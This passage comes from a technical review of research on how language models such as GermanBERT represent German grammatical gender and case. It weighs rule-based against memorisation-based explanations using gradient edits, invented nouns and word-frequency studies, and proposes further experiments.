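M(i, j) = (1/n) Σ_G s_G · m_G(j).

The sum runs over the n networks G that had category i in their training pair. m_G(j) is the average value that network G gives to gradients for category j, and s_G is 1 or −1, chosen so that positive values correspond to i. If i is English *she* and j is the German feminine nominative, a positive entry means that networks trained to recognise *she* tend to place gradients for the feminine article on the same side as gradients for *she*. The matrix isn't symmetric, because M(j, i) uses different networks and different examples.

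The overlap between two *der*/*die* swaps might come from the entries for an article they share. The English and German words are different, so shared article entries cannot explain the link between them.

But the matrix has no controls, such as networks trained on arbitrary pairs of words, so we can't tell how often unrelated categories align. With so many combinations, some will look meaningful by chance. The results vary little between training runs, but an accidental similarity between two categories could be just as stable. Drechsel and Herbold repeated the analysis in Qwen-2.5, a small GPT-style model with 0.5 billion weights, to show that the method also works there, but this doesn't test the link itself.

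Training 45 such large networks takes a lot of compute, so the software can first prune the weights with the smallest average gradients over a few training examples. The pruning test on the nominative *der*/*die* swap shows how much of the top-1,000 list stays the same after pruning.

Keeping 10 percent of the weights gave nearly the same list of most-changed weights as keeping them all. Keeping 1 percent preserved at least 90 percent of the list in most settings. Using more than eight examples added little. Pruning can reduce the memory needed for large comparisons of this kind to about a third.

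An average over eight examples uses no trained encoder or decoder, but it identifies a small part of the model that includes nearly all of the finished update's top weights. Much of the ranking behind the top-1,000 lists must therefore come from the size of the raw gradients. One percent of multilingual BERT is about 1.8 million weights, so the average narrows the search but doesn't determine the final 1,000. Drechsel and Herbold recommend moderate pruning when comparing weights, because more aggressive pruning can change the list even when the encoder still works well.

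## Telling a grammatical feature from the word that expresses it

Two updates that exchange *der* and *die* have the same two prediction targets, whatever the noun's gender and case. They would change some of the same weights even in a model with perfect knowledge of German grammar, because every model must eventually turn its analysis of the sentence into *der* or *die*. The overlap and spillover that Drechsel and colleagues measured could come from this last step, from memorised links between contexts and articles, or from both. These explanations are hard to separate using German definite articles alone, because each combination of gender and case has exactly one article.

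### Spillover from a perfect rule

Imagine a model that chooses articles in two stages. The first stage works out gender and case and never makes a mistake. The second gives each of the six articles a score s, which is 5 for the correct article and 0 for the others, and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual formula,

p(word) = exp(s(word)) / Σ exp(s),

where the sum runs over the six articles. The correct article gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 5), or 96.74 percent, and each of the others gets 0.65 percent.

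Now suppose an edit adds 1 to the score of *die* in every sentence. The probability of *die* rises from 0.65 to 1.75 percent in the masculine nominative, and by the same amount in the feminine dative and genitive, where *der* also starts at 5 and *die* at 0. A researcher who measured only the three *der* cells would see complete spillover, even though the first stage still identifies every cell correctly.

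The table shows the probability of *die* after this edit and two others. One of them also subtracts 1 from the score of *der*, which imitates the article study more closely because the updates there favour *die* relative to *der*. The other, in the last column, assumes that the second stage contains a unit that switches on whenever the rule calls for *der*, and adds 1 to the score of *die* only when that unit is on.

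| Correct article in the cell | Before | *die* +1 | *die* +1, *der* −1 | *die* +1 only if the rule calls for *der* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *der* | 0.65% | 1.75% | 4.43% | 1.75% |
| *das*, *dem*, *den* or *des* | 0.65% | 1.75% | 1.76% | 0.65% |
| *die* | 96.74% | 98.78% | 98.93% | 96.74% |

The *das* and *dem* cells help distinguish a general preference for *die* from memorisation. If an edit simply makes *die* more likely, *die* should gain in those cells too. If the model has stored links from particular contexts to *der*, and the edit redirects those links to *die*, sentences that need *das* or *dem* should hardly change. But a perfect rule gives the same pattern in the last column. No change in the *das* cells would therefore rule out a general preference for *die* without establishing memorisation. A larger change in the *der* cells isn't decisive either, because the edit that lowers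 *der* also produces one.

Drechsel and colleagues published a heatmap showing that, in GBERT, the nominative edit from *der* to *die* significantly changed all six articles, including *die*, in both cells of *das* and both cells of *dem*. They published the exact sizes of the changes only for the cells of *der* and for neutral text.

Comparing sentences within one cell would be a better test. In the two-stage model, the edit shifts log(*p*(die)/*p*(der)) by the same amount for every noun, whether common, rare or invented, because the second stage never receives the noun. If a model instead relies on stored links, the shift should be large where the context resembles the training sentences and small elsewhere. Averages over a whole cell hide this difference. The code and data are public, so anyone with the computing power could repeat the edits and compare common nouns with rare ones.

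The two-stage model is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that GermanBERT or any other model works this way. Drechsel and colleagues reason that a mechanism that tracks grammar should change either the trained cell alone or the grammatically related cells. Their argument has a gap, because the two-stage model tracks grammar perfectly and does neither.

Their conclusion that memorisation plays at least some part is more cautious than that reasoning, and the example doesn't refute it. A uniform push towards *die* also poorly explains the EuroBERT result, where the trained cell changed many times more than the other cells of *der*. Their practical advice to be careful about using language models to analyse a grammatical system is sound, because a researcher who assumed that the weights behind *der* represent the masculine gender would be wrong under either explanation.

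### The same cell with other words

German has other words that agree with the noun, and they divide up the cells differently.

| Cell | "the" | "a" | "this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | der | ein | dieser |
| Neuter nominative | das | ein | dieses |
| Feminine nominative | die | eine | diese |
| Feminine dative | der | einer | dieser |

*Ein* is used for the masculine nominative and the neuter nominative and accusative. The masculine nominative is the only combination of gender and case it shares with *der*, so any part of the model that responds to both words in the masculine nominative, but to neither elsewhere, is much more likely to represent that combination than a particular word.

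Suppose a researcher applies the nominative edit from *der* to *die*, then hides the first word of *Ein Hund beißt den Mann* ("A dog bites the man"). *Eine* should become more likely relative to *ein* if the edit has moved the model from masculine towards feminine, but their relative odds should stay the same if the edit acts only on *der* and *die*. *Dieser* is a weaker test because it covers the same three gender-case cells as *der*, and a model may treat two words with such similar uses alike.

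Adjective endings would provide many more target words. The adjective shows the gender after *ein*, as in *ein kleiner Hund* (a small dog) and *ein kleines Kind* (a small child). The sentences would need an indefinite article because the adjective always ends in *-e* after the definite article in the nominative singular. A researcher could learn an update from *klein* (small) and *alt* (old) and test it on *neu* (new) and *jung* (young).

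Drechsel and colleagues tested only definite articles, so these predictions are still untested. Results for grammatical number are encouraging. Niu and colleagues found a plural neuron that also affected words outside their search, and Boguraev and colleagues found a direction that carried over from one verb to another.

### Gender learned from one word and tested on another

The closest experiment on grammatical gender uses French, where adjectives agree with the noun, so "green" is *vert* with a masculine noun and *verte* with a feminine one. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning of novel noun gender*, taught models the gender of an invented noun through one kind of word and tested them on another. They trained two small left-to-right models, an LSTM (an older type of network) and a twelve-layer transformer,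 on 80 million words of French Wikipedia.

To make a new noun, they averaged the word vectors of a masculine and a feminine noun with similar meanings, such as *bracelet* (masculine) and *bague* (ring, feminine). They replaced the vector of the rarest word in the vocabulary with this average. Then they updated the model once, on one to ten sentences such as *J'ai vu le* ("I saw the") followed by the new noun, and changed only the word vectors. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy after training on a single sentence, where guessing would score 50 percent.

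| Word that revealed the gender | Word the model had to choose | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *le* / *la* (the) | *vert* / *verte* (green) | 96.5% | 82.4% |
| *le* / *la* | *fixé* / *fixée* (fixed) | 97.5% | 90.6% |
| *noir* / *noire* (black) | *lequel* / *laquelle* (which) | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| *brisé* / *brisée* (broken) | *lequel* / *laquelle* | 92.5% | 95.6% |

The transformer learned more slowly. With five sentences containing *le* or *la*, it reached 98.0 percent for masculine nouns and 88.6 percent for feminine ones.

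A stored link between the new noun and *le* could not produce these results by itself, because the test sentences require a word other than *le*. The models must have some information that connects *le* with *vert* and *la* with *verte*. This is better evidence for a gender feature than anything in the German study, but it comes from small left-to-right models and from French, which has two genders and does not mark case on nouns.

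It is also unclear where that information lies. The update changed the new noun's vector and those of other words in the training sentences. In the transformer, it substantially changed the vector for *le* even when the sentences didn't contain *le*, but did not do the same for *la*. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the transformer may group nouns, articles and adjectives by gender because they occur together, rather than treating gender as a property of the noun. They propose repeating the experiment while updating only the new noun's vector.

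In the same study, 25 native French speakers did worse than the models on a similar task. They averaged above 75 percent when the clue was *le* or *la*, but close to chance when it was *laquelle*. People who know French gender can fail such a test, so a model's failure would not prove that it lacks the rule.

### Moving an invented word along one direction

A September 2026 study of English *a* and *an* offers a more controlled way to build new words. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) starts from a direction d, of length 1, that represents the sound distinction behind the choice. The researchers sampled invented word vectors that resemble real ones, removed the part along d and added back a chosen amount α:

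z′ = z − (z·d) d + α d.

Versions of the same invented word therefore differ only along d. The researchers put each version into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", asked the model to translate the sentence into English, and measured the probability of *an* minus that of *a* after "I saw". Changing α strongly shifted this difference, averaged over 500 invented words, in all three models.

The translation task also removes the need for the classifier that Drechsel and colleagues had to add for GPT-style models, because the invented noun appears in the Chinese sentence, before the model chooses the English article.

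The same design could separate gender from the word *der*. A researcher would estimate a direction from masculine to feminine, move an invented noun along it and measure the probabilities of the German articles. Probability should shift from *der* to *die* in the nominative and from *dem* to *der* in the dative. The same change to the noun would then make *der* less likely in the nominative and more likely in the dative, which a general preference for or against *der* could not explain.

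### Invented nouns in German

Tests with invented words go back to 1958, when the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a made-up creature called a "wug" and found that they could form the plural "wugs".

In *Child vs. machine language learning*, Sauerland, Matthaei and Salfner (2025) asked seven chatbots for the plurals of 24 invented German nouns. The list came from a 1995 study in which German speakers rated the possible plurals. German has several plural endings, and linguists often regard *-s* as the default for nouns that fit no other class, although few nouns take it. Sauerland and colleagues gave each answer the rating that people gave the same form, or zero if the form was impossible.

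On average, the chatbots' plurals were clearly less plausible than the ones people preferred. For *Kach*, people preferred *Kachs*, but most chatbots answered *Käche*, *Kache* or *Kächer*. For *Klot*, several gave *Klötze*, which is the plural of *Klotz* (block) and can't be the plural of *Klot*. This looks more like retrieving a similar word than applying a rule.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Each chatbot received each noun once, sometimes with a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", which could make a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. One chatbot seemed to recognise an invented noun from the 1995 study. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best models. Most importantly for articles, the choice of plural ending is much less regular than the choice between *der* and *dem* once the gender and case are known.

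A model can answer correctly without using a rule. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) examined how GPT-J, a GPT-style model, turns invented English adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. It compared GPT-J's choices with those of two kinds of cognitive model, one that applies rules and one that reasons by analogy with known words. Both kinds predicted GPT-J's choices perfectly for adjectives in *-able* and *-ish*, because almost all adjectives in each class take the same suffix. They differed only on less regular classes, such as adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous*, where the analogical models predicted GPT-J's choices better. GPT-J and GPT-4 were also more sensitive than people to how often individual words occur. German articles are highly regular, so correct articles for new nouns might not show whether a model is using a rule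 or analogy.

*Morphology Matters*, by Dang, Raviv and Galke, found that the complexity of a language's word forms predicted how well GPT models handled invented words. But *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), a study of Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, found that the number of speakers was a better predictor than complexity. More speakers usually means more training text, so a poor score may reflect a lack of examples rather than an inability to form rules.

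A suitable test for German articles would have to show an invented noun's gender in one case and have the model supply its article in another. For example, the gap in *Der Bral ist alt. Das Kind spielt mit ___ Bral* ("The Bral is old. The child is playing with the Bral") requires *dem*. If the first sentence begins with *Die Bral*, the gap requires *der*. Copying the noun's article from the first sentence would be wrong both times. A BERT-style model could take this test without retraining.

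### Target words left out of training

Researchers can also hold back the words to be predicted instead of the nouns. Drechsel and Herbold did this for sentiment when presenting their GRADIEND software. They took the ten most frequent positive and ten most frequent negative adjectives from a collection of English tweets and masked them in their sentences. They then assigned 60 percent of the adjectives to training, 20 percent to validation and 20 percent to testing, keeping all sentences with a given adjective in the same group.

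The encoder clearly separated the positive and negative words it had trained on, and separated the held-out words less well. This fits an encoder that has learned something about both sentiment and the individual training words. *Late*, *sick* and *tired* had less negative values than other negative words in their groups, perhaps because their meanings are less negative.

With ten words in each class, the test set contains only about two positive and two negative adjectives, so the result could depend heavily on which words they are. Words such as *bad* and *sad* also appear in similar contexts and may have similar vectors, so an encoder could recognise a held-out word by its resemblance to a training word. The experiment tests only the encoder and doesn't show whether editing the weights would change the probabilities of adjectives left out of training.

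This test is impossible with definite articles alone, because each cell has only one, and holding it out would leave nothing to train on. It would work with the indefinite articles and adjectives described above, but the held-out words would have to be ones the language model already knows. A failure on an unfamiliar word, like the one Mewes and colleagues saw with the new pronouns *en* and *xier*, may be only weak evidence about the grammatical feature.

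### Word frequency and agreement in BERT

The two-stage example assumes that a preference for a word can interfere with a correct rule. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) found evidence for something similar in English BERT models. Their paper, *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, covers the choice between singular and plural verbs, such as *adds* and *add*. They trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so they knew how often each word occurred in the training data and could change that frequency.

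The study compared three hypotheses about how the model learns. If it applied the rule perfectly, frequency would not affect it. If it stored only word combinations, it would fail on new ones. The third hypothesis is that it has learned the correct rule but sometimes misjudges whether a word is singular or plural.

The table gives percentage error rates for subject-verb pairs that had or hadn't occurred together in the training text. The nonsense sentences are grammatical but meaningless, which removes most other clues.

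| | Ordinary, seen pair | Ordinary, new pair | Nonsense, seen pair | Nonsense, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Memorising pairs | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

BERT did only slightly worse on new pairs, so it wasn't simply memorising pairs. But its accuracy depended heavily on word frequency. In nonsense sentences, its error rate was 2.2 percent when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5 percent when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common.

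To test whether frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back controlled numbers of those sentences and trained new models. When singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell as the verbs became more frequent. Probes using BERT's vectors often failed to distinguish singular from plural forms of rare verbs, which suggests a reason for the errors and matches the third hypothesis.

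When the researchers instead made one form much more common than the other, BERT tended to choose the common form even where it was wrong. This time, the probes could still detect the verb's number just as well. Wei and colleagues note that BERT may have the rule but its preference for the common form overrides it, or it may have no rule for those verbs. The first explanation would closely resemble the two-stage example.

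These results make it less plausible that BERT-style models rely only on rules or only on memorisation, but they don't show how German models choose articles. *Der* and *die* are both extremely common, so the lack of examples that affected rare verbs shouldn't affect either article. The nouns vary much more in frequency, and a model may predict the gender of a rare noun with less confidence. An edit could then affect common and rare nouns differently even if the model always applies the same rule, so the comparison proposed earlier would have to account for the model's confidence before the edit.

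### When a word outweighs its context

A related problem appears in research on social gender. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch. They estimated a direction between female and male words and measured where job titles fell along it in sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The vector for *loodgieter* often stayed on the male side despite the pronoun *zij*. The model did much better when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

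This shows that a word's usual associations can outweigh a clear signal in the sentence, at least along the direction the researchers measured. It is little evidence about German articles, because a plumber's gender depends on the person, so context should change it, whereas *Tisch* is grammatically masculine in every sentence. Klein and colleagues also measured vectors, not the model's word choices, and a model may use the pronoun without moving the job title's vector along that direction.

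They also describe a 2020 study by Bartl and colleagues that is more directly relevant to the difference between a feature and its form. German job titles with the feminine ending *-in* were more strongly associated with words for women in every profession, including those with equal numbers of men and women. The test was meant to measure social stereotypes, but its results largely reflected the ending.

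### Languages with a separate form for each cell

If every combination of gender and case had its own article, two gender swaps in different cases would involve four different words, so a shared pair of words could not explain any overlap between their updates. But the control group in the article study has only two pairs of updates with no article in common.

No existing language is an ideal replacement for German. Turkish and Finnish have largely separate endings for their cases but no grammatical gender, so they could help only with case. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest the Bantu languages, which commonly have five to ten genders, and Dutch, where the indefinite article doesn't show gender. They argue that such inconsistent marking would make memorising individual words inefficient and push a model towards a more abstract representation. Nobody has yet tested this with update directions.

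Researchers could also replace the singular definite articles in a German corpus with twelve invented words, one for each combination of gender and case, then train one model on the altered text and another on the original. Wei and colleagues showed that training BERT models on edited text is practical. If an edit to the invented masculine nominative article still affected the feminine dative, the shared word *der* could not be the cause. If the effect disappeared, the shared word would be the likely cause, though that alone would not show whether the original model had memorised the word's contexts or followed a rule.

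The labels would need to be more accurate than those in the article study, because each wrong label would put an invented word in the wrong cell and bring back some of the ambiguity the experiment is supposed to remove.
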